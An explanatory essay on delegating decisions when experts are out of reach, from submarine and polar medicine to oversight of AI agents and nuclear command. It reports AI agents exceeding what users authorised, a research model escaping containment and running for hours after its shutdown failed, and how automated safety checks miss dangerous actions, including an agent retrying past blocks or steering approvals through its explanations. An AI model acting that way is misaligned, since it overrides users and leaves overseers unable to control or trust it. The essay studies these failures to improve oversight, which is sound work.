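On 11 September 1942, Wheeler Lipes, a pharmacist's mate, removed a sailor's appendix aboard the submerged USS *Seadragon*, according to a report by Submarine Squadron Two (1942). In Naval History and Heritage Command's *Appendectomy performed on fourth war patrol of USS Seadragon*, Lipes recalls that the patient was back on duty within days, but that the report caused "a great deal of consternation" at the Navy's medical bureau. Lipes had assisted at many operations, and a doctor had given him advice about appendicitis in case he encountered it on a submarine. His success therefore gives little reason to expect the same of a technician with first-aid training.

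Corpsmen now learn to treat appendicitis with antibiotics, an approach that a submarine doctor, Bruce Rice, proposed in 1964. Geer (1967), in *A Guide for Conservative Therapy Aboard Fleet Ballistic Missile Submarines*, explained how to choose drugs for such severe infections. A submarine has no laboratory that can identify the bacteria, so the doctor has to infer them from the infected part of the body and cannot adjust the treatment later to test results. Geer therefore recommended drugs that together cover many kinds of bacteria, in the highest feasible doses early on. Intravenous fluids and suction through a stomach tube support the patient meanwhile.

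Geer wrote for doctors and offered his advice as a frame of reference, not as dogma, but the same reasoning applies to standing orders for less qualified people. If nobody on site can identify the exact cause, the order can specify a treatment that works for most of the likely causes. This is possible for infections because one combination of drugs can cover many bacteria, but no drug covers both of the cook's possible diagnoses.

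Antibiotics fail in about 15% of submariners with appendicitis, according to a figure that Prucka and colleagues cite. *The medical management of acute appendicitis in a nonsurgical environment* (1990) reviewed nine cases from places without a surgeon. All the patients responded well, though some later had recurrences. The failure rate rises to about 30% within a year and 40% after five years. A missile submarine's patrol lasts two or three months, so antibiotics usually keep the patient stable until the crew is home. If they fail, the fallback is evacuation.

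Whether this arrangement is good depends on how much extra harm late surgery does. Suppose each evacuation does 1 unit of harm. Evacuating 100 patients immediately does 100 units. Giving them all antibiotics and evacuating only the 15 who get worse does 15 units, plus the extra harm those 15 suffer from late surgery. Treating first is better if that extra harm averages less than about 5.7 units for each of the 15. This assumes that the corpsman notices when the antibiotics fail and that evacuation is still possible by then.

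The answer also depends on whose losses count. The Navy counts an interrupted mission among the harms of an evacuation, while the sailor faces only the dangers of the transfer, so he may be better off leaving early even when the Navy is better off waiting. Geer stated openly that the medical officer's goal was to ensure that "no operational commitment need be interrupted for medical reasons". An organisation that writes standing orders for an AI could build in its own interests in the same way. If every question to an expert holds up production, the organisation may order the AI to carry on in cases where the people at risk would prefer it to ask.

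Uncertainty about the diagnosis adds to the risk. *Considerations regarding appendicitis at sea* cites research in which patients with suspected appendicitis fared worst if they had neither a CT scan nor surgery. The article regards treating suspected appendicitis without surgery as a critical error because it delays definitive care. Non-surgical treatment has an 85% success rate, but it can still do serious harm to patients whose illness has been misjudged.

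Prucka and colleagues suggest teaching corpsmen a few operations to reduce the need for evacuation. They cite a NASA working group's conclusion that six months of focused training could bring a doctor who is not a surgeon up to a surgical resident's standard in selected procedures. This is weak evidence about corpsmen, who are not doctors.

### Low evacuation rates and the doctors behind them

Prucka and colleagues report that submariners developed surgical conditions about once per 7,600 to 7,900 person-days, while submarines evacuated someone about once per 170,000 to 214,000 person-days. On 100 British patrols there were 106 medical emergencies that might have led to a hospital stay ashore. Only one patient, who had appendicitis, was evacuated, and 12 went into hospital after the patrol.

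These figures are weak evidence that a submarine can manage almost any emergency on its own. The surgical conditions include abscesses, back pain, cysts and ingrown toenails, many of which would never have justified an evacuation. The number of evacuations also reflects the captain's reluctance to surface, and a sailor who stayed aboard in severe pain and recovered is counted the same as one who was never in danger.

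A more serious problem is that doctors were aboard, so none of these low rates shows what a corpsman can achieve alone. Tansey, Wilson and Schaefer (1979) state in *Analysis of health data from 10 years of Polaris submarine patrols* that on-board physicians made all the diagnosis and treatment decisions on the American patrols from which both evacuation rates come. Scutt and O'Shea (2009) report in *Morbidity rates on Vanguard Class submarines during nuclear deterrent* that British missile submarines have always carried a junior doctor.

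The table adds two later records. The British rate is a rough calculation from one evacuation per 15 patrols, each with about 150 men at sea for three months. The 1996 rate is converted from 2.0 evacuations per 1,000 person-months.

| Submarines | Most qualified person aboard | Person-days per evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| US missile submarines, 1963–1967 | Doctor | 214,000 |
| US missile submarines, 1968–1973 | Doctor | 170,000 |
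| British Vanguard-class missile submarines, over 13 years | Junior doctor | About 200,000 |
| US submarines in the Atlantic, 1996 | Usually a corpsman | About 15,000 |

Evacuations were more than ten times as frequent in the 1996 record as in the older American ones. The lack of a doctor may explain part of the difference, but the missions also differed. Missile submarines on deterrent patrol have an exceptionally strong reason to stay hidden, and the Atlantic figure includes other submarines too. Captains may also have become more willing to evacuate people after the Cold War. In the 1996 study, 63% of the evacuations could have been avoided on a surface ship with surgical facilities, but a doctor in a submarine's tiny treatment room might not have prevented many of those.

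The Navy withdrew its submarine doctors in the 1970s. Sobocinski (2024), in *An undersea medical officer's tale from the Silent Service*, attributes this to a shortage of medical officers after the draft ended and to a report that corpsmen, who already provided most of the daily care, could handle most of the medical work. But a doctor's value lay mainly in the rare cases where a medical decision could keep the submarine on patrol. Henry Schwartz, one of the doctors, recalled setting a leg that had broken at a 45-degree angle, after which the submarine stayed out for another two or three weeks. An average over all cases, most of them minor, is a poor measure of how much a doctor adds, and the same is true of an AI that handles nearly all of its routine tasks well.

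The British doctor is better qualified than the American corpsman but has no opportunity to ask a senior colleague. Scutt and O'Shea found that about one patrol in three had a medical case that threatened the mission, most often appendicitis, and that the doctors managed 79% of these cases on board. They conclude that carrying a doctor reduces evacuations. This is plausible, but their records include no patrols without a doctor for comparison.

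*Reduced physical activity during submarine deployment* (Kirk, Mavropalias and colleagues, 2026) summarises more recent American figures from a study by Hughes and colleagues. US submarines had 1,283 medical evacuations from 2012 to 2020, or about 143 a year. Psychiatric problems caused 24% of them, injuries 18% and other medical conditions 57%. Suicidal thoughts alone caused 12%, digestive conditions another 12%, and kidney and urinary conditions 9%.

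The Navy's protocols cover several of these problems, so a written protocol does not remove the need for evacuation. The protocols may still have kept patients safe until they could be evacuated. Researchers cannot measure that benefit from evacuation counts alone. They would also need to know how many patients the corpsmen treated successfully under each protocol, and how ill the evacuated patients were when they left.

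The best direct measure of corpsmen's work is a study by Jan, which found that they prescribed drugs correctly 84% of the time. The incorrect prescriptions did not necessarily harm patients. More than three quarters of all prescriptions were for painkillers, antibiotics, respiratory drugs and skin or throat medicines, so the 84% mostly describes routine care. Corpsmen could be much less accurate in rare emergencies.

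### Patients missing from the records

Navies try to keep people off submarines if they are likely to need a doctor. A sailor with a disqualifying condition needs a waiver. Before granting one, the Navy considers whether a corpsman could treat a flare-up at sea and how likely it is to require an evacuation, according to Beardslee and colleagues. An organisation could likewise keep an AI away from tasks that are likely to produce an urgent decision nobody present can judge.

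As a result, the records contain hardly any cases like the cook's. Tansey and colleagues counted nine cases of cardiovascular disease in 885 patrols, at least three of which were high blood pressure. They attributed the low number to careful crew selection. With so few heart patients, even a perfect record would not show that a crew could safely treat a heart attack on a submarine.

Their tables also make the results look better, because they include only illnesses that kept a sailor off duty for at least one day and leave out those that ended in death or a transfer at sea. The paper mentions the excluded cases separately, but anyone who used only the tables would miss the worst failures. Prucka and colleagues report four deaths in the earlier American study, from an explosion, a suicide, a brain tumour and inflammation of the heart muscle. Two of the men had seemed healthy until shortly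 before they died.

Many minor problems never reached a medical log. In one study, 82% of sailors had a health complaint in the first 52 days of a voyage, but few sought care. Experts who review only reported AI decisions would likewise miss many minor problems.

Selection affects polar records too. *A Longitudinal Study of Disease Incidence Among Antarctic Winter-Over Personnel* compared 327 US Navy men who wintered in Antarctica between 1963 and 1974 with 2,396 who had volunteered and been accepted but did not go. Those who went had fewer first admissions to hospital during their first six months there. They had also had fewer in the six months before they left, so medical care in Antarctica cannot fully explain the difference. Some of the others may have stayed behind because they had fallen ill.

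### Polar stations in winter

A submarine can surface in an emergency, but staff at a polar station in midwinter may have no similar option and may have to keep a seriously ill patient stable for a long time. *Arctic & Antarctic dermatology* explains that telemedicine lets them consult doctors elsewhere by voice and video, though bad weather and limited bandwidth can interrupt the connection. Stations often have only one medical provider, and other staff help with basic medical tasks.

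The person on site is often a doctor. The review describes how hard it is to recruit doctors with both years of experience and some surgical skill. It also mentions that people who winter at Australian stations must have their appendix removed beforehand. Preventive surgery avoids the need for a holding action, but only for a danger that someone has foreseen. The operation also has risks, and Prucka and colleagues point out that requiring it of healthy people raises ethical concerns.

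India's Maitri station has doctors, an operating theatre, an X-ray unit and a basic laboratory. *Reasons for medical consultation among members of the Indian Scientific Expeditions* reports 1,989 consultations among 327 people on seven expeditions between 1993 and 2011. Injuries accounted for 30% of consultations and digestive problems, including dental ones, for 25%. Circulatory conditions accounted for 152 consultations, or 8%, so heart and blood vessel problems do occur in screened polar crews.

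Consultations ranged from 96 on one expedition to 630 on another. Differences in team size or harder outdoor work may explain some of this, but doctors may also have differed in what they wrote down. The study left out expeditions with incomplete data. It classifies the reasons for each consultation but not how the patients fared, so it cannot show whether the doctors' decisions were right or whether advice from India would have improved them.

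### Advice by radio and e-mail

Merchant ships are closer to the technician's situation. According to *Requirements, Challenges, and Key Components to Improve Onboard Medical Care* (Mohammadzadeh and Gholamzadeh, 2023), international law requires a doctor only on ships that carry at least 100 crew members on international voyages of three days or more. A cargo ship with a crew of 20 can therefore sail without a doctor. Its crew can ask a radio medical advice service for help. Such services have existed since at least 1931, when a hospital in Cuxhaven, Germany, set one up.

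*Telemedicine Services for the Arctic* describes why such consultations are difficult. Consultations on land usually have a health professional at each end, but a doctor advising a ship may be talking to a seafarer with no medical background, in a language that is not the patient's own. The patient's health records are often incomplete, further tests are almost impossible, and help can take a very long time to arrive.

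There is little evidence about how well the advice works. Mohammadzadeh and Gholamzadeh reviewed 18 studies of telemedicine at sea. Eleven used *store-and-forward* communication, in which the ship sends information, usually by e-mail, and a doctor answers later. Six used live contact and one used remote monitoring. Most of the papers described single cases or small series, and the review found no comparative data. The review therefore cannot show whether patients do worse when advice is delayed, or how often a crew member leaves out a symptom that would have changed the advice.

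### Paramedics on offshore wind farms

*Experiences with the quality of telemedical care in an offshore setting* (Hellfritz, Waschkau and Steinhäuser, 2023) reports interviews with 22 German paramedics about their use of remote advice at North Sea wind farms. Each paramedic is the only medical professional on site, with helpers who know basic first aid. Written procedures cover the most common cases, much as standing orders do for ambulance crews. The paramedic makes a live call to a hospital doctor for other cases, advanced treatment and decisions to evacuate.

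The paramedics valued these calls for everyday illnesses, which their emergency training had not covered in depth. But in an emergency they could not use the service until they had treated and stabilised the patient, even though the doctor could answer at once. The equipment was too complicated, and a conversation took too much time and attention, especially for a paramedic who also had to direct untrained helpers. The technician might have the same difficulty if the cook collapsed, even with a perfect connection. An AI already reading the patient monitor could help by writing and sending the message for her.

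Paramedics said they sometimes consulted a doctor for legal protection when they already knew what to do, and in some cases they called after the treatment was over. Such calls add to the doctors' workload without improving the decision. The doctors, who often had patients to see in their own emergency departments, sometimes seemed rushed.

The paramedics and doctors also tended to disagree about evacuation. The paramedics saw it as part of their job to avoid unnecessary evacuations, which are expensive and interrupt work. They thought the doctors sent patients ashore too readily, partly to protect themselves legally. Hellfritz and colleagues did not interview any doctors, who might have said the paramedics kept patients offshore too long.

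The most troubling finding is that some paramedics deliberately steered the doctor's decision. The doctor had the formal authority to decide, but the paramedic controlled much of the information the decision was based on. One paramedic said that when he wanted an evacuation, he described the case exactly as it happened, and when he wanted the patient to stay, he chose his words so that the doctor would not order one. Another said that when he disagreed with the doctor on duty, he called a different doctor he knew.

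The interviews cannot show how common this is, because they covered only 22 men, all with the same employer. The interviewer was a former colleague who knew eight of them personally, which may have made them more candid, but the study did not check what they said against medical records.

At the polar station, the assistant would be in the best position to steer the doctors, because it would probably write the messages. It could do this without intending to deceive them. A summary that begins with the signs of a heart attack and mentions the cook's back pain only at the end could have the same effect as the paramedic's choice of words. Sending the tracing and the technician's observations before the diagnosis, as already suggested to reduce confirmation bias, would help here too. The technician should also have a way to contact the doctors without going through the assistant.

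## AI systems in use: approval, stopping and later review

Coding agents put ordinary users in a position much like the technician's. These agents write software by running commands on a computer, and some commands delete files, change shared systems or send data elsewhere. By the time a risky command appears on the screen, the agent may have done an hour of work that the user, even an experienced programmer, has not followed.

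### Asking the user to approve each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. This is division (a), where the on-site overseer has the final say. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the requests, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

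A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. A plan appears once and describes the work as a whole, whereas requests to run commands can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day. Users seem more willing to disagree when they are asked rarely and can understand the question.

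Many users gave up the power to stop an agent's commands before they ran. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. A broad rule resembles a standing order but lacks its main protection, which is to limit the agent to a named action under named conditions.

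To test how well people review these requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. They also gave the same commands to an automated check. The table shows what happened to the 1,053 commands.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
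|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the check. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

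The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual, and the planted commands were obvious. The trial is good evidence that frequent prompts are a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show how well an attentive programmer would answer a few difficult questions.

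### An automated check in place of the prompt

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and small-team subscribers. It works in stages:

1. Actions that only read files, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without a check. Programmers can usually undo such edits from the project's saved history.
2. A language model looks at every other action and gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking.
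3. If it says to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning at length, and makes the final decision.
4. The agent learns why the check blocked the action and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to ask the user. If no user is available, the process ends.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to get an action approved. The offshore paramedics showed this risk when they steered doctors' decisions through their choice of words.

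Anthropic reports that the quick stage alone would block 8.5% of ordinary actions, and that adding the second look reduces this to 0.4%. The second look also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the full check missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick stage. With so few cases, the true figure for the full check could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

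In the earlier veto calculation, a veto with these rates, which passes 99.6% of good actions and 17% of bad ones, raises the average value of an AI that is right 98% of the time from 9.4 to about 9.7. The poor veto in that example lowered it to 8.66. The new veto is worthwhile until about 99.8% of the AI's actions are good, mainly because it so rarely blocks a good one.

Letting the agent try again weakens the protection. Suppose an agent keeps proposing equally dangerous actions and the check independently has a 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that one gets through before the check blocks three in a row is then about 43%. This case is pessimistic because Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block, but it is the relevant case if the agent's goals are bad.

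How often the check fails also depends heavily on who chooses the cases.

| Test of the automated check | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, after Anthropic strengthened the check | 7% |
| Commands planted in the trial with testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous requests in software operations | 81% |

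The last result, 81%, comes from an outside stress test summarised in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test used deliberately ambiguous scenarios, so the figure is not an estimate of the failure rate in normal use. But many of the risky actions avoided the check because the agent made them by editing project files. Such edits had been classed in advance as safe and reversible, which was wrong in these scenarios. Division (e) also depends on deciding in advance which actions are safe and reversible.

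Anthropic also looked back at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. It also leaves out any harm that the safety systems failed to flag. Anthropic could estimate that harm only by planting known errors or having people review a random sample of unflagged sessions. Anthropic sells the product and chose which measurements to publish, so independent tests are particularly valuable.

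The check allows a division of authority that resembles (e). At Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, research agents work overnight under the automated check, and engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. The check can stop an action immediately, and the engineers decide hours later whether to put the code into use. The delay does little harm because the code is not yet in use. But Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions, so each review may have to cover much more work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems in use.

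### How quickly a stop takes effect

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Its actions could each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model, then added a monitor that examines the whole series of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether the work should continue.

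This corrects false alarms quickly, but it returns the harder decision to the user, who may be unable to tell that an alarm is real when the monitor has noticed something subtle. Users who see many false alarms may also begin to dismiss alarms, much as Claude Code's users approved almost every request. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases with the new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI did not publish the rates, but it judged the missed actions to be low in severity.

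OpenAI relies on specialist staff to oversee its research models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes automated investigators that examine suspicious activity and pass likely violations to safety and security teams. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. According to The Next Web (2026), responders then had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, even if they had no proof of danger.

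This was not enough in September 2026, when a research model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for about two and a half more hours before someone stopped it by hand. A faster monitor would hardly have helped, because most of the delay came after a qualified person knew about the problem.

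OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. OpenAI's most capable models now train without live internet access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models' output also stops if the central system fails. By contrast, the queueing system described by Saketos and colleagues released the AI's answer when the experts had no room for another question.

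The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system decides to stop the model. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take three or four actions during the halt. Before that, it would take 90 if the alert took 15 minutes, and another 180 if responders then investigated for half an hour. Most of its actions would therefore come before the order to stop. Reliability matters as well as speed, because a halt designed to be fast can still fail, as the September shutdown did.

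Stopping a research model is relatively harmless, unlike halting the cook's treatment. The company loses only computing time and can usually restart the job later. But stopping a model can't retrieve information it has already sent out, so OpenAI also restricts what the model can reach.

### Driverless taxis during a power cut

A passenger in a Waymo driverless taxi can press a button to make the car pull over, but usually has no way to judge the car's plan. When its software has low confidence about a situation, the car can send a question to remote staff, who normally reply quickly but leave the driving to the car.

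On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a sudden rise in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for confirmation that they added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

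A small overload is enough to cause this. Suppose the staff can answer 100 questions a minute and the cars send 120. After half an hour, 600 questions are waiting, and a new one takes about six minutes to reach the front. The queueing models described earlier mostly treat questions as arriving independently, but a power cut makes a whole fleet send the same question at once. Average demand is therefore a poor guide to how many reviewers a system needs.

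The holding action failed for a related reason. One car waiting at a junction is a minor nuisance, but dozens can block the streets, including for emergency vehicles. A holding action that is safe for one AI system may be unsafe when many copies take it at once.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer confirmations. In effect, it replaced thousands of separate requests with a general permission. Whether this was wise depends on how often staff would have told a car not to go, which cannot be inferred from the number of successful crossings.

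### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a programme in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The programme excludes some riskier categories, such as opioid painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before patients can receive them. After that, the AI can renew prescriptions in that class without prior approval, and physicians' review happens afterwards. Each class of drug begins under division (b) and moves to division (d).

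Prescription renewals suit this approach better than the clot drug does. The patient has usually taken the medicine before, and a reviewer who finds a mistake may still be able to cancel the remaining supply. Waiting for approval can also do harm if the patient runs out of an important drug. But some mistakes cause harm quickly, for example if the patient has recently started another medicine that interacts dangerously with the renewed one.

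A batch of 250 is enough to detect common errors but not rare ones. Even if physicians found no serious mistakes in the batch, the true rate could be about 1.2%, or 120 serious mistakes in the next 10,000 renewals. The initial batch may also contain few patients with unusual combinations of illnesses. Later review should therefore include renewals that the AI classified as straightforward.

The American Medical Association objected that using AI without physicians' input poses serious risks to patients. The programme's design doesn't resolve this objection by itself, because physicians who approve nearly all of the first 250 prescriptions may have found the AI reliable or may have started approving out of habit. Inserting some prescriptions with known errors would help show which, as a similar check did in Anthropic's trial with testers.

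### What reviewers of AI systems see

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss a mistake by looking only at the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, July 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test.

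The scientists found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. With a different group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result. The polar station's remote reviewer faces a similar problem, because a correct diagnosis doesn't show that the assistant will reason correctly about the next patient.

Reading everything an agent did can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The answer was two city names, but the record was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read. They also warn against relying on an agent's own explanation of its reasoning, which can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

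The laboratory's lead researcher used a quicker check on another task, classifying the leg movements of a walking fly. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the agent's analysis. An expert could choose such checks in advance and have someone less qualified carry them out, much as the doctors could tell the technician which signs to watch for. But the plot would not reveal every error. It could still look normal if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame.

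Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need knowledge of the system, a clear view of its actions, control over what it may do, and the ability to intervene in time. They criticise companies for adding pause buttons and approval requests without giving users the knowledge to use them. Their evidence consists of detailed cases, which show how oversight can fail but not how often. The people they observed were scientists testing agents in their own field, and a less qualified overseer would presumably find the same work harder.

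Later review can also fail because reviewers lose interest. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. They skipped most of the students' 2,493 interactions with it. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, which would come to at least 480 for the group over twelve weeks.

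The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive and did not know whether their comments made any difference. For most of the study the comments had no effect, because the lecturer wanted to assess their quality before using them. The researchers used them to change the assistant's instructions once, in the ninth week. In Christiano's terms, the latency of this oversight was up to two months, even if a tutor read a conversation the next day.

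The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Nobody had decided how much help the assistant ought to give, and better software could not solve that. If an organisation uses such judgements to train an AI, the AI may learn the reviewers' inconsistencies. Somebody has to set the standard, and take responsibility for it, before review begins.

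Faas and colleagues gave the tutors new tools in the final weeks. They particularly liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read and a page where they could discuss examples with one another. The filter made the work less monotonous, but if reviewers choose the interesting conversations, they may miss errors in the dull ones. The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they found, so it can't show whether any of the tools improved oversight.

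### Whether reviewers keep their skills

All forms of delayed oversight depend on experts keeping their expertise. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that AI may erode that expertise. People maintain their judgement through practice, and a capable AI takes over the work that gave them practice. For example, a lawyer who spends two years checking contracts written by AI may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. As the AI improves, its overseers do less of the work themselves, and its remaining errors become harder to find.

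The argument is plausible, but the article offers little direct evidence for it. Its example of the lawyer is hypothetical. It also cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system was wrong, although they had the information to catch the mistake. Those errors show automation bias, which can affect people whose skills are intact. The article's figures on how quickly AI has overtaken experts on difficult science questions show that overseers may fall behind, but not that they have lost any ability they once had.

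More direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. It also covered only a few months, and doctors might recover the skill with practice.

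The technician at the polar station has few diagnostic skills to lose, so this danger mainly concerns the doctors overseas. If the assistant handles every routine heart tracing, they may see only the difficult ones, and always with its diagnosis attached. The World Economic Forum's article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. The doctors could practise on a random share of the station's cases, making their own diagnosis before seeing the assistant's, as already suggested to reduce confirmation bias. Their results over time would also show whether they were losing skill.

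## Rules for acting out of contact, and who is blamed

The doctors overseas may still have their skills but be out of reach when the cook falls ill. Organisations that expect to lose contact write down beforehand who may make decisions until it is restored. These rules also affect who is blamed, because an investigation usually begins with the person who had authority at the time.

### Nuclear weapons on submarines

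Public histories describe two main safeguards on a submarine's nuclear weapons. The crew may fire only on an order from the political leadership, and more than one officer must agree before the crew can carry it out.

Under joint consent, any officer can stop a launch, but none can release one alone. If each of two officers would wrongly agree in one case in 100, and their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly agree in one case in 10,000. A justified order would fail about twice as often as with one officer, since either could wrongly refuse. But officers in the same control room share the same information and strain, so their errors are probably linked. The polar station would have this problem if it released the clot drug whenever the assistant and the technician agreed, because the technician's agreement adds little if she usually accepts the assistant's diagnosis.

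An order from above also requires a working connection. Gower's *United Kingdom* describes a British system with several transmission paths and fallbacks, designed so that the Prime Minister can order a launch at any time. In case it fails, each of the four missile submarines carries a *letter of last resort*. Each new Prime Minister writes the four identical letters by hand. According to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), the crew opens its letter only if it determines that Britain has been attacked and that no orders are coming.

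Forces News lists four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or join American or Australian command if possible. Outsiders cannot confirm this list. Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* reports that in 2026 the Ministry of Defence answered a freedom of information request by saying it held no documents on the options. Thin Pinstriped Line's *the bomber will always get through* (2024) argues that the letters matter far less than people assume.

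A letter of last resort is a standing order that takes effect partly because contact has been lost. This is dangerous because a broken radio also causes silence, so the crew needs separate evidence of an attack. On the older Polaris submarines, a letter from the fleet's commander set out the conditions for opening the Prime Minister's letter, according to *Letters of last resort* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A rule at the polar station like "give the clot drug if the doctors have not replied within twelve hours" would not require any separate evidence. A fallen aerial would then be enough to permit giving the drug, even though it is no evidence that the cook's aorta is intact.

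The Prime Minister also has an easier task than the doctors in one respect, because whether to retaliate is largely a question of values, which a leader can settle in advance. The doctors would have to determine a fact about a patient who was not yet ill.

### The B-59 incident

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped signal charges to make it surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme heat and equipment breakdowns aboard the Soviet submarines near Cuba. The United States had told Moscow that it would use small charges as a signal, but Soviet submariners later said this message never reached them.

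The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer aboard. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow, thought war might have begun, and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, and decided to surface.

Arkhipov described a different moment of danger at a conference in Moscow in 1997. He said the submarine had already surfaced when an American aircraft flew over, blinded the men on the bridge with its lights and fired close by. A captain could have taken this for an attack, dived and used the torpedo. The National Security Archive thinks this account implicitly confirms that the captain, Savitsky, could have fired. Some historians, drawing on other crew members' memories, add that Savitsky did order a dive and that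 Arkhipov called it off after noticing an American ship signalling. History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* reports that Savitsky panicked and came close to launching.

Several points remain in dispute:

- *Whether Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied.* Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, doubted Orlov's story.
- *What the orders allowed.* Material from a 2002 conference in Havana, which Daily Kos (2003) quoted, describes orders that permitted the torpedo's use if an attack had holed the hull. Other recollections describe a requirement for an order from Moscow.
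- *Whether Arkhipov had a formal veto.* Popular accounts often say that three officers had to agree. His seniority and Savitsky's respect for him could also explain his influence.

Thomas Blanton, then director of the National Security Archive, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Even if Blanton was right, this is a single case, and it became famous because the decision not to fire was justified. Arkhipov was an experienced officer who could recognise a signal and challenge a captain. Holding fire also left everyone safer, whereas stopping treatment might kill the cook.

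The incident does support giving weight to what a person on site can see. If Arkhipov called off the dive because he noticed the signalling, that one observation mattered more than any theory about whether war had begun. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that four days later the US Navy forced another Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing a crucial fact, that it too had a nuclear torpedo.

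### The master of a ship

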